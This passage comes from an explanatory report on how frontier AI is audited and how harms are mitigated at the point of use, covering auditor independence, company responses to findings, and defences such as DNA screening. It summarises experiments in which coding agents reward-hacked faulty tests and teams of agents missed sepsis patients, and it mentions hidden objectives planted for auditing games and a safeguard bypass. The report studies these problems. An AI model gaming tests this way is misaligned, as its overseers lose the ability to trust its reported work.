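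People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post on the subject by directing him to AEF-1, and his second post is his reply. They could fairly add that the standard sets a minimum and that its general duty to disclose conflicts would arguably cover a pending job offer. But a general duty leaves evaluators to judge their own conflicts, and specific questions are easier to enforce. It would be simple to add a question about the past four years and another about talks about a job.

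His objection about future access is harder to address. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which removes the conflict of interest that Gujarat's central pool addressed. But it hopes for deeper access next year, and its reputation partly depends on getting it. An evaluator that exists to study frontier models can do little if developers deny it access. Only a legal right of access, or a government that assigns the evaluators, would take that power away from the companies.

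### How many people can do this?

An independent auditor is of little use if it doesn't know what to look for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, regularly tested commercial face recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. *Outsider Oversight* notes that the agency started measuring them only after the *Gender Shades* audit. In 2019, the agency found that some people were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men.

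Nobody has published a reliable count of organisations qualified to audit frontier AI. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office selected 20 organisations when it sought experienced evaluators for a workshop in July 2026. This only roughly indicates the field's size, since some good evaluators may not have applied and some participants may not be able to run a full audit. The same few organisations also appear repeatedly. METR, for example, is embedded at Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's four assessors and helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

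Auditing may not require very many people. If each of the three areas in the GovAI design required a team of six, the size of Apollo's, covering about five frontier developers would take 6 × 3 × 5, or 90 people. Rotation and sick leave would raise the total somewhat, but a government or a group of foundations could afford it.

Finding the right 90 people is the difficult part. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. For the hardest assessments, the GovAI paper calls for expertise comparable to that of a senior alignment researcher. AI companies most want to hire those same researchers, and many who become auditors will have worked at a frontier company. Excluding everyone with past ties might therefore leave too few auditors, so the paper favors disclosing conflicts of interest and managing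 them case by case.

Audits of AI hiring tools need statisticians and employment lawyers, who are much easier to find. A regulator can therefore set stricter rules on independence and still have enough qualified auditors.

### Accrediting auditors and inspecting their work

Accreditation could help buyers and regulators recognise a competent auditor. The term usually applies to organisations, while certification applies to people. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people working in or around AI assurance. They agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how to apply those requirements and who should accredit auditors. Some interviewees conduct audits or train and certify auditors, so they had an interest in the answer, yet they warned that certification might not make audits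 much more effective.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms. This makes sense because an exam covering both impact ratios and hidden objectives in a frontier model would be either too easy for one job or irrelevant to the other. The EU's AI Office is developing a score for external evaluators' qualifications and independence, including whether they are free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The proposal could still change.

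An accreditor judges whether an auditor is capable of good work, but somebody also has to check the work itself. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers the auditors of listed companies, sets standards, examines a selection of their audits and can fine or ban auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

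There is decent evidence that such inspections improve audits. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their audit firms, which allowed the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) to compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with those who didn't. The auditors facing inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

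But in 46 percent of the audits that the board reviewed in 2023, its staff still expected to report that the auditor had lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The board picks many of its cases because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. People also move from the board to the firms it oversees. KPMG hired some of them and used confidential information to learn which of its audits the inspectors would examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

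A similar board for AI would need access to auditors' unredacted files, or it would have to take their word, as the public does. California's planned registry of auditors does not provide that access. The board would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the AI companies.

A board could, however, partly get around the problem that prevents AI auditing from copying Gujarat's repeat checks. It could plant a known fault in a model, as in the hidden-objective game, and record which of its auditors find it. The board would then have a correct answer to mark against, at least for the kinds of fault it knows how to plant. This would measure skill better than honesty, because an auditor who finds a planted fault in a test may still keep quiet about a real one at a company it hopes to work with again.

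## What happens after an audit finds a problem?

Auditors seldom have the power to fix the problems they find. They rely on the developer or deployer to do it, and the audit laws passed so far rarely require this. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) considers this a basic fault in New York's hiring law, which made employers publish audit results showing bias but let them keep using the tool.

The fullest evidence on how frontier AI companies respond to audit findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also led the paper arguing that auditors need white-box access.

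### 179 serious findings

Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Many did not call for a response from a company, so the researchers narrowed them down.

The researchers kept a finding if it was adverse, was based on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and indicated a credible safety hazard. They used the developers' own public safety frameworks to define hazards, which makes it harder for a company to object that outsiders invented the standard. They kept 211 findings, or 19 percent of the total. Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

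For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to have publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such mitigation for 154 findings, or 86 percent.

Governments did not make up for this. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

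### What a missing response could mean

A company may have fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the people who found the fault. It may also have acted before the evaluators published anything, since evaluators often show their findings to the developer first. If companies silently fixed a share *s* of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be

(25 + 154*s*) / 179.

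The fix rate is 14 percent if companies made no silent fixes, 57 percent if they silently fixed half of the 154, and 100 percent if they silently fixed them all. We can't tell from the public record which figure is closest.

There are other reasons for caution. Findings from the summer of 2026 had been public for only a few months when the study appeared. Some findings, such as that a model has become much better at hacking in general, have no obvious fix. People can reasonably disagree about whether a mitigation is proportionate. The study covers evaluations of all kinds, and a company might respond more readily to an auditor it had hired.

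Some of the 25 findings with a response may also describe problems that still exist, because a documented mitigation may not have worked.

The 86 percent figure is therefore a good measure of how seldom outsiders can confirm that companies acted on serious findings. It is a poor estimate of how often companies ignore them, because some may fix a problem without saying so. The missing hiring audits in New York were similarly hard to interpret. A bank choosing between two models can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, and neither can a legislator deciding whether voluntary evaluations are working. Companies could easily remove much of this doubt by saying that they have corrected a particular fault and who found it. They can do this without explaining to attackers how the fault worked.

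### Face analysis before and after an audit

*Gender Shades* is the best-documented case of an audit that led to a correction. In May 2017, its researchers tested gender classification software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. In December they sent the companies the results with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published the names.

Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added software from Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the software's highest error rate minus its lowest across four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

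| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 points | Not measured | 8.7% |
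| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 points | Not measured | 6.6% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two audited companies took about six months. Amazon and Kairos had error rates close to those the audited companies had before the audit. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and the audited companies might have improved their products anyway. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so the audit probably contributed.

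The repeat test also corrected a claim by IBM. The company had run its own version of the audit and reported that its corrected software had an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the cases in which the software was at least 99 percent confident.

A later audit suggests that Amazon responded once researchers had named it too. *Saving Face* (2020) tested gender classification on a different set of photographs and found gaps of 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 points for Amazon. Both companies had updated their software after public audits. The gap for Clarifai, another vendor, was 19.1 points. But Microsoft and Amazon both had larger gaps on other face analysis tasks. *Saving Face* infers that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that someone has publicly audited.

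Better accuracy also didn't settle whether police should use face recognition at all. In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. It took mass protests as well as audits to win these concessions, which went much further than a software update.

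### Private reports and quick fixes

Some findings lead to a fix with no public pressure. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI showed that an attack using the flaws got past the system's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described concrete security improvements from CAISI's work.

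These arrangements can work very well, but they depend on developers' goodwill. When the UK institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI reported a fix that the institute could not properly test. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its newest models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

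### Why some findings lead to change

All 154 findings without a documented response came from published reports and concerned an identifiable model or developer, so publicity and a named target are not enough to secure one. *Gender Shades* had both advantages and several others. The researchers gave the companies time to respond before publication, the *New York Times* covered the results, and the audit named three competitors, so each had to worry that the others would improve first. Raji and Buolamwini then checked the corrections themselves.

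The companies also had commercial reasons to act and did not need a legal duty to make them do so. Fixing the bias in face analysis reduced the overall error rate, which made the products better. OpenAI had an equally obvious interest in fixing a vulnerability that attackers could use against its customers.

A company is likely to be much less willing to fix a problem if that means postponing a release or giving up a profitable feature. Suppose, for illustration, that a delay would cost a developer $50 million. A critical report might not persuade it to wait, and neither would a fine of $1 million, the most that Illinois can charge for a first violation. A legal duty to fix faults should therefore matter most where the fix is expensive. This is partly conjecture, because nobody has run an experiment on AI companies like the one on polluting plants in Gujarat, and the two success stories may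 not be typical, since they are well known because they succeeded.

Medical device recalls show how a legal duty works in practice. A recall means removing or correcting a device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted about 900 recalls a year over five years. AI-enabled devices are already subject to recalls. A study of these devices, reported by MedTech Dive, found that 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorisation and that devices validated on patient data had fewer recalls.

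Recalls don't guarantee safety either. The FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with one recalled breathing machine. The reports don't prove that the machine caused the deaths, but they have raised questions about how well the agency oversees recalls.

### What a duty to fix faults would contain

The Belfer Center study compares the organisations that evaluate frontier AI with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies would respond more consistently with formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation (correcting the problem), verification and follow-up. Legislators would have to turn these mechanisms into specific obligations.

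The finding first has to reach everyone who can act on it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes sending the full report to both the company and the body that oversees the auditors, so that someone outside the company knows what needs correcting. If a fault involves both a model and a customer's use of it, the developer and the customer would each receive the part that concerns them.

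Other developers may also need to know about the problem, because an attack that works on one model often works on others. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observe that many researchers tell only one developer about a flaw, or tell nobody, partly because they lack legal protection. They propose a standard report form and a central office that would send each report to every company affected.

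The company should then have to accept or contest the finding by a fixed date. Auditors make mistakes, and a company forced to act on a mistaken finding could make its product worse. The EU's platform law already lets a platform explain why it won't follow an auditor's recommendation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators could publish unresolved disagreements alongside their findings. For serious risks, a regulator would have to settle the dispute, since publishing a disagreement doesn't change the product.

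Somebody at the company also needs the authority to order the fix. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes did not make clear who had the power to decide. A law could require each company to name a senior person who must sign its response to the audit.

Deadlines should depend on how severe the fault is and should limit how long the finding stays secret. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days and asks the finder to keep the details private while it works on a fix. A law could cap how long the details stay private.

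People also need protection while a problem is being fixed. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20 applicants a week and the vendor takes 13 weeks to fix it, 260 people will be wrongly rejected. The employer could avoid this by having recruiters read the applications until the new version is ready. The developer of a more dangerous system might have to suspend it and meet stated conditions before restarting it.

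The UK's AI Security Institute did this voluntarily after agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and committed to tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute made all three changes before resuming most of its testing, and lists the work that remains. The weakness of this example is that the institute judged whether it had met its own conditions.

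An outsider should therefore retest the system. How long this takes depends mostly on how often the fault occurred. An attack that works half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), so five straight failures would be good evidence that the company had changed something. A fault that appeared once in 1,000 uses would require about 3,000 tests without a recurrence, by the rule of three. The auditor should also try variations, because a company can block one form of an attack and leave the underlying weakness in place.

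Someone must also track unresolved findings. Ireland's RAIU, which investigates railway accidents, publishes a table of how many safety recommendations from each year remain open. It lists 114 of the 117 recommendations from 2008 to 2015 as closed, but only 64 of the 139 from 2016 to 2022. With a similar public list for AI, Casper and his colleagues would not have had to piece together much of their answer from scattered announcements. AI findings would need to be resolved much faster, since a company may replace a model several times in the time a railway takes to close a recommendation.

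The US accounting board gives an audit firm 12 months to correct weaknesses in its quality controls, and publishes its criticisms if the firm doesn't. A regulator could do the same with AI developers, and could add fines or a suspension for the most serious faults. Groves warns that companies may treat small penalties as a cost of doing business, or wait to see whether anyone enforces the law.

Correcting a system does not help the people it has already harmed, such as applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool. A full duty would require the employer to tell these applicants about the bias and, if the job is still open, to reconsider them. Groves also recommends giving people a way to query or challenge an audit's result, which would help when the auditor has missed the harm.

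If companies had to fix what auditors find, they would press auditors harder to leave findings out or call them minor. They would also have more reason to refuse voluntary audits. Legislators who want to impose this duty would therefore probably have to make audits compulsory and take the choice of auditor away from the company.

Even then, the developer would be unable to fix some faults in every copy of a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user within hours. Once it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

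## What can mitigations in each application do that audits cannot?

Application-specific mitigations act where the harm would occur, so they work even against models that no auditor has examined. An email provider, for example, can block a scam written with a model even when the developer can't fix every copy of that model. The people running these mitigations also often know who is using an output and for what, which an auditor of the model can't know. The main drawbacks of these mitigations are that thousands of organisations have to adopt them, many without the money or skill to do so, and that some harms are too large to contain once they begin.

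### Why the same output can be harmless or harmful

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as a manager's email might. Only the file is malicious, and the model writes the email without access to it. A developer who wanted the model to refuse to write any phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write ordinary emails too.

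Suppose people ask a model for a million urgent work emails, and 100 of the requests come from criminals (the figures are invented). If the model can't tell the requests apart, a developer who wants to block 90 of the criminal ones has to block about 900,000 honest ones too. A mail filter can inspect the link and the sender's address. If it catches 90 percent of phishing emails and wrongly blocks one honest email in 1,000, it stops the same 90 but blocks only about 1,000 honest emails. An auditor has the same problem as the developer, because testing the model can measure how persuasive the emails are but not who will send them.

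Attackers can also divide a job into harmless-looking parts. Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a phishing campaign in which AI scans social media, picks targets and writes the messages. The plan that connects these steps exists only in the attacker's own software. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed that attackers can combine individually safe models to do harmful tasks that none of the models does reliably alone.

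The title of the 2024 essay is stronger than its argument, which mainly concerns deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and they accept that some outputs, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, are harmful whoever requests them. They also see some use in testing models and training them for safety. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), sensibly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, so blanket statements don't help.

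The argument is also weaker for today's agents than it was for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign may see the target list, the fake login page and the stolen passwords, which together leave little doubt about the purpose, although a careful attacker can give each step to a different model. Developers could give models more context, such as access to a user's private data, but *AI as Normal Technology* warns that this would create new ways to steal data.

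Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a model can always be misused, so they would have outside testers find out what attackers can newly do with the best models and warn the people who have to defend against it, rather than certify that misuse is impossible. They prefer third parties for this work because a developer has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. If it proved that its model could run a complete hacking campaign and had no way to prevent this, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

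### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general way to find such measures. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given what AI can do and who has access to it. It compares this to preparing for climate change rather than cutting emissions.

The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, people gain access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Audits of developers mostly concern the first two steps, while adaptation interrupts the last three. The paper gives the example of a phishing attack on an arms manufacturer. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and letting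 only a few of them open sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't rely on what he steals (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues think society will need more of these mitigations because powerful models keep getting cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company claimed it could match that performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Audit laws aimed at the largest companies, like the one in Illinois, will miss many developers who reach the same capability later. The arms manufacturer's precautions work whichever developer's model the attacker uses.

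The paper presents adaptation as a complement to work on the models themselves, and it recommends third-party assessments too.

### Agents that behave worse in teams

Two experiments from November 2026 show that accidents depend on context too. In both, researchers took models that mostly behaved well alone and had them work in teams.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, so writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected counted as cheating. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of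 those that saw only honest work.

Small details of the workplace, which a deployer controls, strongly affected how often agents cheated. With no cheating teammate in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still copied it. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat (20 percent of agents still cheated) than afterwards (82 percent).

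Vaid therefore suggests that a system should mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The results also suggest handing new problems to a fresh agent that has only the first agent's notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 percent of new problems in the same conversation, but fresh agents given only their notes cheated on 39 percent, close to the 32 percent for agents that had never seen an accepted cheat.

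Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and began with a planted cheat, so they don't show how often this happens in real companies. The choice of model also mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An auditor could have found that difference, but only by testing agents alongside the graded work of other agents, as Vaid recommends. The experiments are stronger evidence against auditing agents one at a time than against auditing models in general.

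*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, on two tasks. In one, they had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss to save money. In the other task, they had to recommend news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation.

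The table shows how far teams scored above or below a single agent on safety, in percentage points. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis, ordinary team | Sepsis, team with safety lead and document | News, ordinary team | News, team with safety lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | +25 | −3 | 0 |
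| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −7 | −17 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | +1 | −12 | −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +18 | −14 | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | +6 | −15 | −4 |

A gap of 59 points means the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements and to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change anyone's code. Either measure alone was less reliable. Having agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help.

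The researchers attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the job, so they were less likely to run the finished software on real data, notice the missed patients and fix the problem. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the average gap in the sepsis task but only 16 percent in the news task, where other factors must explain most of it.

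The single agent's choice isn't necessarily the right one, since software that treated everybody would catch every case at great expense. All the models were also Anthropic's. But in the table, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the news task and the largest on the sepsis task, so an auditor who had tested it only on news would have had little warning about sepsis.

The best remedy varies with the application as well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each served a different person. In a simulated clinic, success meant booking an urgent patient in time and rebooking the patient whose appointment had to move. Instructions that included not offering urgent patients alternatives in place of a same-day visit raised the success rate for Claude Opus 5 from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. When agents shared a computing budget, it helped to appoint a leader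 to decide which jobs mattered most.

### Medicine: acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can prescribe only topical treatments, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

The short drug list prevents some of the worst possible mistakes. Because it contains only topical treatments, it excludes isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects. An auditor could estimate how often the AI would prescribe isotretinoin to the wrong patient, but if the software enforces the list, the AI can't prescribe it at all.

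Physicians are supposed to catch the remaining mistakes in three stages, which Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and can stop a bad one before the patient receives it. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, when the patient may already be using the cream. After that, they check a weekly sample. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that organisations will introduce AI in roughly this way, giving it important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones.

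This leaves some risk. A patient whose rash isn't acne may lose weeks to the wrong treatment, and some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. Even if physicians find no serious error among the first 500 patients, the error rate could still be as high as about one in 167, by the rule of three. How much later checks catch will depend on the size of the sample. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10 percent. At that rate, reviewers will probably notice a repeated fault but miss a rare one, since they have a 10 percent chance of seeing any particular bad prescription but an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one of 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰).

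The pilot also gives patients some protection if the safeguards fail. Nolla's 12-month contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also lets the company share anonymised patient data with state-vetted third-party auditors.

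In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctronic's AI can renew nearly 200 drugs, so the pilot's safety depends much less on a short list of permitted drugs.

### Cybersecurity: the PHP fixes

On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The news leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others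 temporarily limited access to their sites.

An audit of OpenAI or Google could not have closed these holes, because the flaws were in PHP. The models had done something useful by helping to find them, though the same finding would have been just as useful to a criminal. Preventing a wave of break-ins required the PHP maintainers to write fixes and the people who run websites to install them. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

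The remaining danger is to unpatched sites, and its size depends on how quickly they install the fix compared with how quickly attackers find a working method. Suppose half of the sites still unpatched install the fix every three days (an invented rate). If attackers take nine days to find a method, one site in eight is still exposed by then, but if AI cuts that time to three days, half are. Faster patching would offset some of this. If half the remaining sites installed the fix every day and a half, only a quarter would be exposed after three days.

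Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can keep up with attackers in the long run. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that for years anyone has been able to download software that finds certain bugs at a scale no human can match. Defenders adopted these tools and gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. They acknowledge that security was worse on the early internet, when teenagers could for a time take down leading shopping sites. The PHP episode fits their view because defenders found the flaws first, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case and the escape was narrow.

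### Biology: screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, which most people without the right equipment would have to order from a company. Many suppliers screen each order for sequences from dangerous viruses and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want them. *AI as Normal Technology* favours this kind of defence because it works whether the buyer learned the method from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. The supplier also knows the exact sequence and the customer's name, while a chatbot may have received only a few general questions about biology.

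Screening DNA orders can prevent a would-be attacker from getting the material, but only if suppliers do it well. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped them. A buyer can also evade screening by splitting an order between companies so that none sees the whole sequence, or by buying a machine that makes DNA. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover privately funded buyers.

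AI can also help people evade screening. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI protein-design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, and the screening software missed many of them. After its makers improved it, the software caught an average of 97 percent of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

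With a 3 percent miss rate, an attacker who tries 20 different versions has about a 46 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.97²⁰), assuming the chance of missing each is independent. Such an attacker would also set off many alarms, so suppliers could stop him by reporting suspicious customers to one another. If a supplier rejects an order and tells nobody, he is free to try elsewhere.

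### Can deployers afford it?

Checking a model once at the developer is cheaper than asking every school and clinic to defend itself. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of that cost, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but say there is no legal way to make them.

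Small organisations don't always have to do the work themselves. An email provider filters phishing for millions of customers, and a hosting company can update PHP on thousands of sites at once. These defences are downstream of the AI model but still cover many users. This argument is less convincing where the defence has to suit a particular workplace. If a hospital runs its own team of AI agents, for example, somebody at the hospital has to notice that the team needs a safety lead.

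Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, and for rewards to people who report flaws. They admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing this well. They suggest this is partly why politicians prefer to restrict AI companies, which requires the cooperation of far fewer people.

### Harms that come too fast or are too large

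Societies often adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades to implement after most people understood the dangers. AI develops much faster, and some damage may be permanent if nobody stops it early. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release frontier models in stages to give defenders time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan also see some value in a short delay, but estimate that models with public weights trail the best closed ones by only a few months. A few months may be enough time to fix a programming language but not to retrain a country's hospital staff.

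In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project objects that even this is too optimistic. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to invalidate any argument about what it can't do. If so, defences designed for today's attacks could become obsolete before most organisations had installed them. But faster progress would also make audit conclusions outdated sooner, so it doesn't favour audits over mitigations. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, which is a reason to invest in recovering from them however well anyone checks the models.

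Recovery is a poor plan for a pandemic, because deaths can't be reversed the way a bank can refund a stolen payment. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that misuse could kill thousands or millions of people, but still thinks that strict limits on who can have powerful models would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She prefers a strategy built on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Some of these defences, such as DNA screening, act before anyone dies. But a defence against catastrophe has to work nearly every time, and the evidence on DNA suppliers suggests that screening doesn't yet. For the few capabilities that could cause a disaster on this scale, safeguards in the model are therefore worth having as well, even though they will sometimes fail or block an honest scientist.

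Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about AI causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. They consider that risk speculative and expect a system that behaves badly to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. Vaid's results give reason to doubt this, because those agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, and an employer who saw that might well have moved them to team projects. Deployers' safeguards also don't apply to a model that its developer uses only internally.

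### Who checks the safeguards?

A mitigation can fail without anyone noticing, so relying on mitigations doesn't remove the need for auditors. The DNA suppliers presumably believed their screening worked until somebody sent them a disguised order. Physicians who review hundreds of sensible acne prescriptions may start approving them without looking closely. A safety lead may be named in a document but do nothing.

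Safeguards in a specific application can be easier to test than a frontier model because the tester usually knows the right answer, whereas an auditor can't know in advance whether a model has hidden aims. A tester can send employees a fake phishing email and count how many click on it. A clinic can add 30 deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue awaiting a physician's approval. If the physician rejects all 30, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 10 percent by the rule of three. If the physician approves five, the clinic learns that its safeguard is weak before a patient is harmed.

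## What has to be settled while a system is being designed?

A safeguard at the point of use can't always make up for a decision the developer made much earlier. Many US health systems use algorithms to find patients with complex needs, who then get extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms and found that it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. The bias came from the quantity the developer had chosen to predict, and doctors corrected very little of it, even though they made many of the final decisions about whom to enrol.

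### Predicting cost instead of need

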